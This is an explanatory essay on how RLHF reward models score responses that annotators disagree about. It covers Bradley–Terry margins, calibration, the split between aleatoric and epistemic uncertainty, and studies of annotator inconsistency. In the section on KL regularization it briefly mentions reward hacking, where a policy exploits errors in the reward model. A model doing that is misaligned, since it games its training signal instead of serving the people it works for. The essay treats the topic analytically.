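# How reward models score contested and unfamiliar inputs

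## Reward models, comparisons and uncertainty

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a score, a single number that estimates how much people would prefer that response. Developers train it on human comparisons of responses, then use its scores to train another model, usually a chatbot. They use this method because it is hard to write a rule for what makes an answer tactful or a summary good, but almost anyone can choose which of two answers they prefer.

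The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) describes its standard form. Developers fine-tune a language model on good examples. Annotators then compare pairs of its answers, and the developers fit a reward model to the annotators' choices. Finally, the developers adjust the language model, now called the policy, so that its answers score higher. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) credits the method with the success of ChatGPT's release and treats it as one of several components in training current models.

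### From a choice to a score

One of Lambert's examples shows the steps. In February 2025 he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. One poem was in neat rhyming couplets, and the other was in looser verse with a line about a three-second memory. Unlike the question of who is president of the United States, the question of which poem is better has no right answer.

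When an annotator prefers a poem in couplets to a looser one, the dataset records only the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response. It doesn't show whether the annotator hesitated for a minute or thought both poems were dreadful. In some annotation schemes, people also rate how strongly they prefer one response, but Lambert reports that developers mostly discard these ratings. Meta's Llama team proposed using the ratings in training for Llama 2, but dropped them for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains.

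The reward model is typically a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal state at the end of the text into one number. It scores the prompt with A, then the prompt with B. The difference between the two scores is the margin, and a formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model, converts the margin into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(score of A − score of B), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

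The formula starts from the assumption that every item has a hidden positive strength, and that A beats B with probability equal to A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. The score is the logarithm of the strength. A margin of 1 therefore means that A is about 2.7 times as strong as B, which is less decisive than it may sound:

| Margin (A minus B) | Predicted probability that a person prefers A | Training weight of a label for A | Training weight of a label for B |
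|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.88 |

The last two columns concern the training step. Training minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's choice. Each label for A adjusts the network's parameters to raise A's score relative to B's, and the size of the adjustment is proportional to one minus that probability. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that the adjustment shrinks as the model becomes more confident in the choice the annotator made. Labels that contradict the model's ranking produce the largest adjustments.

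With these weights, the margin converges to the value where the upward and downward pushes cancel. Suppose 100 people compare the two poems and 60 prefer A. The 60 labels for A each push the margin up with weight 1 − P, and the 40 labels for B each push it down with weight P. The pushes cancel when 60(1 − P) = 40P, which gives P = 0.6 and a margin of about 0.4. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) states that, in general, minimizing this loss pulls the predicted win rates toward the human win rates in the data.

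When a pair has only one label, that label can't show whether the preference is 60:40 or 99:1. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) criticises the loss for giving preferences of 0.51 and 0.99 the same hard label. On its own, a single label for A would push the margin up without limit. The rest of the data limits it, since other annotators may have rejected similar couplets, and so does the common practice, which Lambert mentions, of training on the data only once. A margin of 0.4 is therefore often inferred from similar comparisons rather than from votes on that pair.

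Only differences between scores for the same prompt are meaningful. Adding 5 to the score of every goldfish poem leaves each predicted probability unchanged. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that the constant can differ from prompt to prompt, because the comparisons don't determine it. If a goldfish poem scores 3.1 and an answer about income tax scores 1.2, the scores don't show which is better. If another goldfish poem scores 2.7, only the 0.4 difference between the two poems is meaningful. A score is high only relative to other responses to the same prompt, and even that ranking is "underdetermined outside the coverage of the data", according to the same work.

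### Calibration

A predicted probability of 0.6 is trustworthy if the reward model is calibrated, meaning that its predicted preference probabilities match how often people express those preferences. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) explains the idea with weather forecasts, where it should rain on 30% of the days with a 30% forecast of rain. Similarly, when a reward model's margin implies 0.6, people should choose the higher-scoring response in 60% of those comparisons.

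The usual summary number is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, sort the predictions into bins, take the gap in each bin between the average predicted probability and the observed frequency, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the data. Say that a reward model has predicted 100 comparisons:

- In 60 of them it gives the higher-scoring response a probability of about 0.60, and people choose that response 33 times, or 55%. The gap is 0.05.
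- In the other 40 it gives about 0.90, and people choose that response 30 times, or 75%. The gap is 0.15.

The ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.09. This model is overconfident, and more so where it is surest.

Real reward models have similar or lower errors. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for attaching uncertainty estimates to reward models, found errors below 0.1 on RewardBench, a standard test set of chosen and rejected responses. *WildReward* (2026) reports an error of 2.76% on another benchmark. Its developers measured this on half of the test data, after fitting a curve from raw margins to probabilities on the other half. The raw margin was a usable signal of confidence there, but they did not treat it as a probability.

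A low ECE doesn't show that a reward model can tell better responses from worse ones. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) notes that a predictor can reach zero error by always returning the dataset's average. Similarly, a reward model that gives every response the same score predicts 0.5 for every pair. If each pair is counted in both orders, as *RewardUQ* does, the observed frequency must also be 0.5, so the ECE is zero even though the model can't distinguish between any two responses.

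Averaging within a bin also hides errors on contested comparisons, the pairs where annotators disagree about which response is better. Suppose a model predicts 0.6 for every pair in a bin, and the response it favours has 90% support in half the pairs and 30% in the other half. The average support is 60%, so the bin looks perfectly calibrated, even though the model understates a near-consensus in the first half and favours the minority's choice in the second. Benchmarks of this kind also typically store only one chosen and one rejected response per pair. The calibration error then shows whether the model's confidence tracks its accuracy across many pairs, but not whether 0.6 matches a 60:40 split among people on any one pair.

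Calibration and accuracy are related but separate. Thies and colleagues tested reward models on RewardBench 2, where each model must find the best of four responses, and found that better-calibrated models tended to rank higher on the leaderboard. The correlation was strong but imperfect, highest for safety and staying on topic and lowest for mathematics and following precise instructions. They suggest that quality in the first two areas comes in degrees, whereas a single mistake ruins a proof. They also left out the benchmark's "Ties" category because their test requires a single best answer. That was reasonable for their purpose, but ties are close to the cases of most interest here.

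### Two kinds of uncertainty

A reward model can predict 0.5 for two reasons. Suppose a thousand people have compared the goldfish poems and split evenly, and another thousand would do the same. Then 0.5 is the best possible prediction. This is aleatoric uncertainty, the spread in the human labels, which more labels of the same kind would not remove. Now suppose a reward model trained only on English text is given two poems in Welsh. It may also predict 0.5, although Welsh readers might agree almost unanimously on the better one. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from gaps in what the model has learned. More or better data would reduce it.

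Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty add up to the total variance, as *RewardUQ* sets out. For example, two reward models might fit the training data equally well, with the annotator's choice coded as 1 for A and 0 for B. If both models give A a probability of 0.5, the variance of the choice is 0.25, and all of it is aleatoric. If one gives 0.9 and the other 0.1, the average is still 0.5 and the total variance is still 0.25. But each model's prediction now implies a variance of only 0.09, which is the aleatoric part. The remaining 0.16 comes from the difference between the models and is the epistemic part. Ensembles, which are groups of reward models that score the same input, build on this idea.

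A single score doesn't show whether people disagree about an input or the model has learned too little about it. Hahami and colleagues state that ordinary reward models trained with the Bradley–Terry formula provide no uncertainty about their scores. The margin between two scores gives a probability that one response is preferred, but a probability near one half is compatible with either cause or both.

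The division also assumes that a fixed reward function lies behind people's choices and that any spread in the labels is random noise around it. This is the usual statistical set-up, which *RewardUQ* adopts. The assumption is mathematically convenient and may be roughly true for factual questions. But for the poems, it means treating people who prefer B as noisy observers of the same quality that others see in A, so the label "aleatoric" covers both careless clicks and settled differences of taste.

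### Optimizing against the score

Reward model scores matter because developers use them for policy optimization, which means changing a language model, or selecting among its outputs, to raise the score.

Best-of-n selection is the simpler method. It draws n responses from the starting policy, scores them all, and returns the one with the highest score. The language model does not change. Only the order of the scores matters, so the top response is selected whether it leads by 0.01 or by 5.

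Selection still shifts the distribution of outputs, and researchers measure the shift by the KL divergence. For each response that the new policy produces, take the logarithm of its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, then average. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. For best-of-n, many papers gave the divergence as

log n − (n − 1)/n

which at n = 16 comes to 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.8 nats. A response picked in this way is then, as a geometric mean, about six times as probable as it was before. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula is an upper bound and not an equality. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. However large n grows, the divergence never passes log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula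 climbs without limit. The formula comes close when each single response is improbable and the n draws rarely repeat, which is the normal situation for long answers. Beirami and colleagues also showed that the selected response beats a fresh draw from the starting policy at most n/(n + 1) of the time, or 94% at n = 16. The reward itself is the judge of those wins.

The other way is reinforcement learning, which changes the policy's parameters step by step so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Developers subtract a penalty for distance from the starting policy, and so maximize

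average score − β × KL divergence from the starting policy

where β sets the price of moving away. According to *KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF* (2025), the penalty serves to prevent reward hacking, in which the policy exploits errors in the reward model, and to keep the model's command of language intact.

The optimal policy under this objective multiplies each response's original probability by e^(score/β), then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. The arbitrary constant for each prompt cancels out, so the odds between two responses change by a factor of e^(margin/β). In the goldfish example, annotators split 60:40, giving a margin of 0.4. If the starting policy was equally likely to write either poem, then with β = 1 the optimized policy writes A in 60% of the cases where it writes one of the two, matching the annotators' split. With β = 0.1,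 the odds become e^4, about 55 to 1, and that share rises to 98%. Real training only approaches this optimum, but it too can turn a mild majority among annotators into near-uniform behaviour. The same would happen if the 0.4 had come from a guess about a kind of poem that no annotator had ever read.

Lambert remarks that all of RLHF assumes that human preferences exist, and that some behavioural economists doubt this. Even if they do exist, it is unclear what a high score measures when people have reached no verdict on two responses or were never asked for one. Goodhart's law, the usual warning about proxies, assumes a true objective from which the proxy diverges under heavy optimization. There is a further argument that such optimization is dangerous even where no determinate objective exists, because the policy still moves toward high scores, and a confident score can then take the place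 of a verdict that people never gave.

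## Finding out why annotators disagree

When 60 people prefer one response and 40 prefer the other, the right score depends on why they split. There are at least four possible reasons.

Annotators may disagree because some of them made a mistake. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe a question about an algorithm for finding a generator of the multiplicative group of integers modulo n. One response recommended the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which finds prime numbers and is no use here. Annotators who don't know number theory could easily prefer that response, but their preference is no reason for a reward model to prefer it too.

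Annotators can also disagree because their tastes differ. Another prompt in the paper is about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer was 356 words long and the other was 53. People who like detail and people who like brevity will keep disagreeing about this pair, and neither group is wrong.

Annotators sometimes disagree because the request is underspecified. When a user wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is a database program), one response described itself as a robust and scalable server, while the other printed a command prompt and waited for input. Both are sensible readings of the request, so the annotators may only be guessing differently about what the user wanted.

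Finally, a judgment can stay unsettled even after people have learned the facts, understood the question and thought about it. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) describes surveys that asked which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. A thoughtful person might be unable to decide, or might choose one patient on Monday and the other on Friday.

### What annotators disagree about

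Published datasets often hide the disagreement, because they give one combined label per pair. Zhang and colleagues obtained the individual annotations behind two datasets, made up mostly of real user requests:

- MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses with four annotators each. The annotators chose a response or declared a tie, and said whether their preference was slight or significant.
- HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five annotators each. They rated the helpfulness of each response from 1 to 5, and Zhang and colleagues treated a gap of one point as a slight preference and a larger gap as a significant one. They also put back the high-disagreement pairs that the published version leaves out.

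A pair counted as diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better, unless all the preferences were slight or ties. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one annotator who significantly preferred it.

They also report weighted Cohen's kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones and is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It was low for both datasets, at 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

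To find the causes, the researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and drew up ten categories. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to about 160%:

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecified request | 20% | 22% |
| Style: length | 38% | 44% |
| Style: format (lists, headings, paragraphs) | 20% | 32% |
| Style: aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
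| Style: technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals: safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals: what the chatbot is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals: one response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals: both responses refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Style accounts for about half of the causes assigned in MultiPref and two-thirds in HelpSteer2. Few of the causes involve moral questions. The closest categories are safety and refusals, which mostly concern how a chatbot should handle an awkward request. In one case, a user asked why Latinos are privileged, both responses challenged the premise, and annotators disagreed about which challenge was better. The low share of moral disagreement probably reflects what people ask chatbots more than how far they agree on ethics. MultiPref includes prompts from a dataset about harmful requests, which may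 explain why safety appears there and not in HelpSteer2.

The categories are usable but imprecise. Three authors independently labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset. Their kappa was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2 when only identical sets of causes counted as agreement. Krippendorff's alpha, a similar statistic calculated here to give credit for overlapping sets, was 0.68 and 0.62. With samples of 50 to 150 pairs, a figure of 20% could also be off by six to eleven points by chance.

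Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than annotator error. I expect this is true of the necklace, but we can't conclude from the taxonomy that it's true in general.

 

The researchers inferred the causes from the text of the responses, without asking the annotators. If one answer is much longer than the other, length is a plausible reason to disagree, but the annotators could still have chosen carelessly. The taxonomy also can't show how much of the disagreement careless annotators cause, because it has no category for them. Its "errors" category refers to errors in the responses.

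Evidence from another dataset has the same gap. In *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling*, Jia, Song and colleagues (2025) studied 10,794 votes on creative and everyday requests from LMArena, a site where users compare chatbots. Users picked a winner 78.8% of the time. But two other annotators who reviewed 50 of these comparisons found both responses acceptable in over 92% of them. Differing tastes would produce this result, but so would people picking more or less at random between two decent answers.

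### Asking the same person twice

We can tell these apart by asking the same people again. Suppose 100 people split 60:40 over the two goldfish poems. Perhaps 60 of them reliably prefer the couplets and 40 reliably prefer the looser verse, or perhaps nobody has much of a preference and each person picks the couplets with probability 0.6. One round of voting looks the same either way. In a second round, people with fixed tastes all repeat their answers, whereas people choosing at random do so only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4).

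Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many labels don't record a stable preference. They draw on survey research, including a 1964 study in which Philip Converse found that people asked the same political question months apart often gave almost unrelated answers.

They looked for similar behaviour in PRISM, a dataset of conversations in which people rated chatbot responses. They found 44 cases where an annotator had given the same response to the same prompt ratings at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times, at 10, 50 and 100.

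The researchers sorted the 44 cases by hand. They judged that 25 reflected no real preference, 14 reflected a preference made up on the spot, 4 came from confusion or inattention, and 1 came from a real but unformed view. In one of the 14, an annotator scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model at 87 and then at 54. The answer could seem balanced or evasive, depending on what the annotator had in mind that day.

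The researchers selected these cases because the ratings had changed, so, as they acknowledge, the cases show that people contradict themselves but not how often. In their broader analyses of PRISM, 19.9% of 683 pairs of similar items were inconsistent in one analysis and 54.9% of 43,933 pairs in another, though both used the same similarity threshold. Of the 44 selected cases, 18 were greetings, thanks and the like, and only 4 involved contested values. Inconsistent ratings of a greeting like "Hi there!" are unsurprising, and four cases are too few to reveal much about moral questions.

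For *PluriHarms*, a newer dataset on harm, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people each rate the same 150 prompts from 0 (benign) to 100 (maximally harmful). They deliberately chose many borderline prompts, such as a question about which objects the academic literature most often documents in self-harm incidents. People with more experience of online toxicity gave higher ratings, while more educated, male or liberal people gave lower ones. But personal traits explained little of the variance in ratings, only 2.3%, or 6.9% when combinations of traits were included, compared with 27.3% for features of the prompts.

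Ghafouri and colleagues used these ratings to test the effect of wording. They picked three pairs of prompts that one researcher judged to ask for the same thing in different words. In 16.7% of 281 comparisons, the same person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. The rate was 5% for questions about Goldman Sachs executives and 24% for requests to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems. One person rated the two reactor prompts 100 and 0. The average rating was 80 for the first reactor prompt and 65 for the second. Random carelessness wouldn't produce that gap, but some raters may have seen a real difference between the requests.

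The paper's most prominent result is weaker. The abstract states that filtering out highly inconsistent annotators flips the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and shifts average ratings by over 13 points. In the experiment described in the appendix, the researchers split the annotators into a more consistent and a less consistent half, repeatedly sampled five people, and checked whether most of them rated a prompt above 50. Compared with sampling from everyone, sampling only from the more consistent half flipped 17 verdicts, and sampling only from the less consistent half flipped 11.

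With 150 prompts, filtering out the inconsistent annotators changes 11.3% of verdicts. The two counts add up to 28 prompts, or 18.7%, which may be where the headline figure came from. The 13 points are the gap between the two halves, so dropping one half would move the overall average by about 6.5 points. Dropping a random half would also flip some verdicts, because prompts with average ratings near 50 are sensitive to who is in the sample.

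"Inconsistent" also has an unusual meaning here, which is how much a person's ratings vary within a theme, such as child harm or privacy, relative to their ratings in general. Someone who carefully separates mild from serious prompts about privacy could count as inconsistent, while someone who rates them all at 90 would not.

Studies that repeat identical questions are more informative. In the kidney surveys, the same people answered the same questions ten times over two weeks, with only the order changed. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) describes a similar design with five sessions and 1,227 participants who passed every attention check. Six scenarios appeared twice in each session, with the patients' positions and features shuffled so that participants wouldn't simply remember their answers. Ghafouri and colleagues note that in the more widely used preference datasets for chatbots, the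 same person rarely rates an output twice.

### Three meanings of error

Even with perfect information about the annotators, someone has to decide what a reward model should predict. The three obvious targets are the majority's choice, the distribution of choices, and the verdict of an idealized judge who is careful and fully informed and has had time to reflect.

Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, define the distribution target as the fraction of users who prefer one response to the other. For the goldfish poems, where 60% of people prefer A, the choice of target changes which of three reward models is best:

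| Target | Model predicts 0.95 for A | Model predicts 0.60 for A | Model predicts 0.45 for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority's choice (A) | Right | Right | Wrong |
| Distribution (60% for A) | Off by 0.35 | Exact | Off by 0.15 |
| Idealized judge, if the judge prefers B | Wrong | Wrong | Right |

The majority's choice is the usual target because it is easy to obtain and gives every pair a definite answer. But it ignores the size of the majority, so scoring a model against it can't penalize the model for being far too confident.

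Predicting the distribution of annotators' preferences works well when they differ in taste. It is less attractive when they make mistakes. If 60% of annotators prefer a wrong answer involving the Sieve of Eratosthenes, a model that predicts the distribution perfectly would give that answer a probability of 0.6. This approach also needs many annotators per pair. Padmakumar and colleagues tried a method that needs fewer. They asked three annotators how many people out of ten would prefer each response, then averaged the estimates. An annotator who prefers A can then report that most people would choose B, but the method measures beliefs about other people's preferences, and those beliefs could be wrong.

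Appealing to an idealized judge works best when annotators disagree because some of them made a mistake. A competent mathematician, for example, can settle the question about generators. It is less clear that the question about the kidney patients has a correct answer, since two well-informed and careful judges might disagree, or one might remain undecided. If so, a reward model can still mispredict how people would vote, but there is no correct answer to compare its score with.

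### The case for noise

The three targets mostly coincide if disagreement is noise around one right answer. The majority of a large enough group would then agree with the idealized judge, and the split would only reflect how hard the answer was to identify.

Ordinary carelessness could produce about as much divergence as Zhang and colleagues found, without any difference in values or tastes. Suppose every pair has a clearly better response, and each annotator independently picks the wrong one 10% of the time. Four annotators will then fail to agree on 34% of pairs, and three annotators on 27%. Zhang and colleagues observed rates of 39% and 24%.

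Defenders of this view can also improve the noise model. Ghafouri and colleagues discuss versions of the Bradley–Terry model that give each annotator their own reliability, and others that let difficulty vary by item. The noise model can even account for an annotator who would choose A in 75% of contexts, by treating them as having a weak preference for A.

However, the simple version predicts too much agreement. Two annotators with 10% error rates would agree on 82% of pairs, which gives a kappa of 0.64 if each response is equally likely to be the better one. The actual figures were 0.268 and 0.389. Ties and differences in the strength of preferences explain some of the gap, so this comparison is only suggestive.

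A more flexible model could fit the low agreement, but a good fit wouldn't show what the labels mean. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that developers should treat different kinds of response differently, discarding a label from someone who didn't read the text but keeping one from someone who prefers short answers. They add that the noise skews in one direction, because their less consistent annotators gave lower harm ratings. This is weaker support for their argument because of how they measured consistency.

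The necklace example is harder to explain as noise. We could call a preference for the 53-word answer an error only if we knew the correct length for advice about necklaces, and that length more plausibly depends on who is asking. Noise explains disagreement about number theory well, and probably many careless votes elsewhere, but that doesn't mean there is a right answer every time annotators disagree.

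### Labelling an item

The following procedure would sort contested comparisons into mistaken, divided and unsettled ones. The idea of repeating questions comes from Ghafouri and colleagues and from the kidney studies.

1. Ask many people, and let them answer "no difference" or "can't decide" as separate options. On an evenly split item, the margin of error is about 20 percentage points with 25 people and 10 points with 100.
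2. Point out any checkable errors in the responses and ask again. If the split mostly disappears, label the item mistaken.
3. Rewrite the request to remove ambiguity, with one version for each sensible reading, and explain what "better" means. If each version now has a clear winner, replace the original item with the new versions.
4. Ask the same people again after a week or two, with the responses in the opposite order.
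5. Ask those who still disagree whether people who chose the other response are mistaken or just want something different.

An item is divided if people give stable answers and see their disagreement as a matter of taste or need. It is unsettled if many people change their minds or can't decide, or if stable camps each think the other is mistaken. People who consistently answer "no difference" are indifferent, which is a reason to call the pair a tie.

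Explaining the criterion in step 3 matters because stable answers can still mislead. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Each will give the same answers when asked again, but the two will disagree even if they share the same values.

The full procedure is expensive, so it makes sense to use it only on a sample of contested items. A cheaper check is to have each annotator label 5% of their items twice, which Ghafouri and colleagues estimate would add $250 to a $5,000 budget. This identifies unreliable annotators, but not unsettled items.

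Four annotators answering once, as in MultiPref, can't support these labels. Ignoring ties, these are the chances of each result for different levels of support in the population:

| True support for the more popular response | All four agree | Three against one | Two against two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 50.0% | 37.5% |
| 60% | 15.5% | 49.9% | 34.6% |
| 75% | 32.0% | 46.9% | 21.1% |
| 90% | 65.6% | 29.5% | 4.9% |

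A three-to-one vote is about equally likely whether the population is evenly split or 75% of people agree, so it is almost useless for distinguishing the two cases. A two-to-two vote is better evidence that an item is contested, but about a quarter of evenly split items will get a unanimous vote in at least one of two rounds of labelling.

 

Over 10,000 pairs, the errors on individual items average out, so four annotators are enough to show that disagreement is common and on which kinds of prompt it occurs. But because each annotator judged a pair only once, adding more pairs wouldn't show whether they would give the same answers again.

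## Measuring a reward model's preference on contested comparisons

Whatever the reason annotators split, a reward model still scores each response. Ideally, the margin between the scores would be narrow when the vote was close. But in the most direct test so far, margins were about as wide on pairs that divided people as on pairs where they agreed.

### The margin that a split should produce

When every annotator's label goes into the training data, a 60:40 split in favour of A gives a margin of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Many developers instead train only on the majority choice of several annotators, which widens the margin.

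With three annotators, A wins if all three prefer it (probability 0.6³ = 0.216) or if exactly two do (3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432). In total A wins 64.8% of the votes, and the best margin rises to ln(0.648/0.352) = 0.61. With five annotators, A wins 68.3% of the votes and the best margin is 0.77. The same thing happens at other levels of support:

| Share of people who prefer A | Best margin, every label used | Best margin, majority of three | Best margin, majority of five |
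|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 1.69 | 2.16 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 3.55 | 4.75 |

People's preferences are the same in every column. A model trained on the votes of five-person panels can be perfectly calibrated about what such a panel would choose and still be overconfident about what one user would choose.

Discarding tied votes widens the margin further. Suppose four annotators vote on each comparison and the developers drop every two-to-two tie. With 60% support, A wins 72.6% of the remaining comparisons, for a margin of 0.98. The margin is wider than with five annotators because the dropped ties were the clearest evidence of disagreement.

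All these margins depend on the model treating pairs with the same support alike. A large network trained on one label per pair can get a lower training loss by memorizing the labels. If 60 of 100 similar pairs are labeled for A and 40 for B, a model that gives every pair a margin of 0.41 toward A has an average loss of 0.67, while a model that gives each pair a margin of 3 toward its own label has an average loss of 0.05.

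A model that favours A by 3 on every new pair of this type matches 60% of the labels, as the ideal model does, but its loss is 1.25 instead of 0.67. A developer who checks only accuracy wouldn't notice the higher loss.

Using every annotator's label limits the memorization. If three annotators chose A and one chose B, the loss for that pair is lowest when A's reward exceeds B's by ln 3, or 1.10, regardless of the network's size. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, 2025) also keeps the disagreement as a soft label, to fit a group of reward functions that split in the same proportion as the annotators.

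### Margins by level of agreement

Zhang and colleagues tested reward models on the two datasets for which they had individual annotations. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open language model from Meta, and for each dataset trained one Bradley–Terry model on the majority's choices and another on every annotator's label. HelpSteer2 has ratings from 1 to 5, so they also trained regression models on it to predict a response's rating by minimizing the squared error.

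They then sorted about 500 held-out pairs from each dataset by how much the annotators agreed. In the agreed preferences, no annotator rejected the majority's choice. In the agreed ties, most annotators called the responses equal. The diverging pairs are those described earlier, and the strongly diverging pairs are the subset in which each response was significantly preferred by at least one annotator.

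For each pair, the researchers recorded the probability that the model gave to whichever response it scored higher. This number can't fall below 0.5. It measures how decisive the model is, not whether it is right. These are the averages in the paper's 2024 preprint:

| Group | MultiPref: pairs | Majority labels | All labels | HelpSteer2: pairs | Majority labels | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
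| Agreed preference | 127 | 0.786 | 0.669 | 298 | 0.751 | 0.718 |
| Agreed tie | 141 | 0.663 | 0.580 | 117 | 0.673 | 0.631 |
| Diverging | 178 | 0.798 | 0.663 | 147 | 0.722 | 0.678 |
| Strongly diverging | 74 | 0.820 | 0.690 | 69 | 0.731 | 0.694 |

On MultiPref, the model trained on majority labels was about as decisive on pairs where annotators diverged (a probability of 0.80) as on pairs where they agreed (0.79), and it was most decisive where they diverged strongly (0.82). A probability of 0.80 corresponds to a reward margin of about 1.4, more than three times the margin that a 60:40 split warrants.

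The HelpSteer2 results are milder. Both Bradley–Terry models were slightly less decisive about diverging pairs than about agreed ones. The regression model trained on all ratings scored the two responses 0.57 points apart on diverging pairs and 0.68 apart on agreed ones, but the gap was 0.69 on strongly diverging pairs.

Training on all labels made the models less confident on both agreed and diverging pairs. On MultiPref, the average probability fell by 0.12 for agreed pairs and 0.14 for diverging pairs. On HelpSteer2, it fell by 0.03 and 0.04, respectively. The drop was slightly larger for diverging pairs, as it should be, but the difference was far too small to separate the two groups.

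Still, the all-labels model's average probability of 0.66 on the diverging pairs isn't obviously wrong. When four annotators with clear preferences disagree, they split 2:2 or 3:1, so a sensible probability lies between 0.5 and 0.75. The model's larger fault is that it is underconfident on the agreed pairs, where it gave the response it scored higher a probability of only 0.67.

Some of the pairs that all four annotators agreed on probably divide the wider population, and those four happened to be like-minded. If every level of support from 0% to 100% were equally common, the average support behind a unanimous vote of four would be 83%. This is a reason to expect the model to be less than certain, but not to lower the target to 67%.

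A plausible but untested explanation for wide margins on pairs that divide people is that many of these pairs differ in some obvious way, such as length or format. A reward model that has learned that annotators on average like longer answers will score a long reply much higher than a short one, even if a large minority wants the short one. Jia and colleagues found signs of such a preference when they ranked 12 chatbots with a leading reward model. The ranking had a correlation of 0.43 with one made for a user who wants detailed analysis. One way to test the explanation would be to compare agreed and diverging pairs that have the same difference in length.

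### Small margins as a warning sign

Inflated margins could still be useful if the diverging pairs had the smallest ones, because developers could then find those pairs and remove them from training or handle them separately. Zhang and colleagues tested this using AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen strongly diverging pair has a smaller margin than a randomly chosen agreed pair. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

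They included two large public reward models, Skywork with 27 billion parameters and NVIDIA's Nemotron with 70 billion, which they tested on MultiPref only. Accuracy here is the share of individual annotators' labels that the model matched:

| Reward model | MultiPref: accuracy | MultiPref: AUROC | HelpSteer2: accuracy | HelpSteer2: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork (27B) | 65.1% | 0.494 | – | – |
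| Nemotron (70B) | 63.8% | 0.400 | – | – |
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Regression, majority labels | – | – | 66.9% | 0.488 |
| Regression, all labels | – | – | 67.5% | 0.481 |

Every model did slightly worse than chance, and training on all labels made no consistent difference. With about 70 strongly diverging pairs in each test set, the standard error is about 0.04, so most of these results are indistinguishable from 0.5. The exception is Nemotron, which scored 0.400 and usually had wider margins on the divisive pairs.

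A reward model should give two responses a margin of zero when everyone thinks they are equally good, and also when half the people strongly prefer one and half strongly prefer the other. A single margin can't distinguish these cases, so the AUROC depends on whether agreed ties count as agreed pairs. Zhang and colleagues describe the task as separating significantly diverging pairs from "high-agreement preferences", which probably excludes agreed ties, but the phrase is ambiguous.

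Including agreed ties would make the test unfair to any model with a single score. An ideal model might give agreed preferences a margin of 2.2, diverging pairs 0.4 and agreed ties 0. On MultiPref, each diverging pair would then have a smaller margin than all 127 agreed preferences and a larger one than all 141 agreed ties, so the AUROC would be 127/268, or 0.47, even though every margin was correct.

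The averages by group are better evidence because they keep the ties separate. On MultiPref, both Bradley–Terry models were more decisive about strongly diverging pairs than about agreed preferences, so a small margin wouldn't be a useful warning even with the ties excluded. On HelpSteer2, they were a little less decisive about the diverging pairs, so a small margin might carry some information. Agreed ties had the lowest average in every column. Reward models seem somewhat able to recognise pairs that people find equally good, but much less able to recognise pairs that people disagree about.

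Noise in the groupings, each based on only a few annotators, also doesn't fully explain the poor AUROC. On the same test data, Zhang and colleagues' models that predict a spread of ratings reached 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.65 on HelpSteer2. These modest figures mean that the text of the responses contains some information about whether people will disagree.

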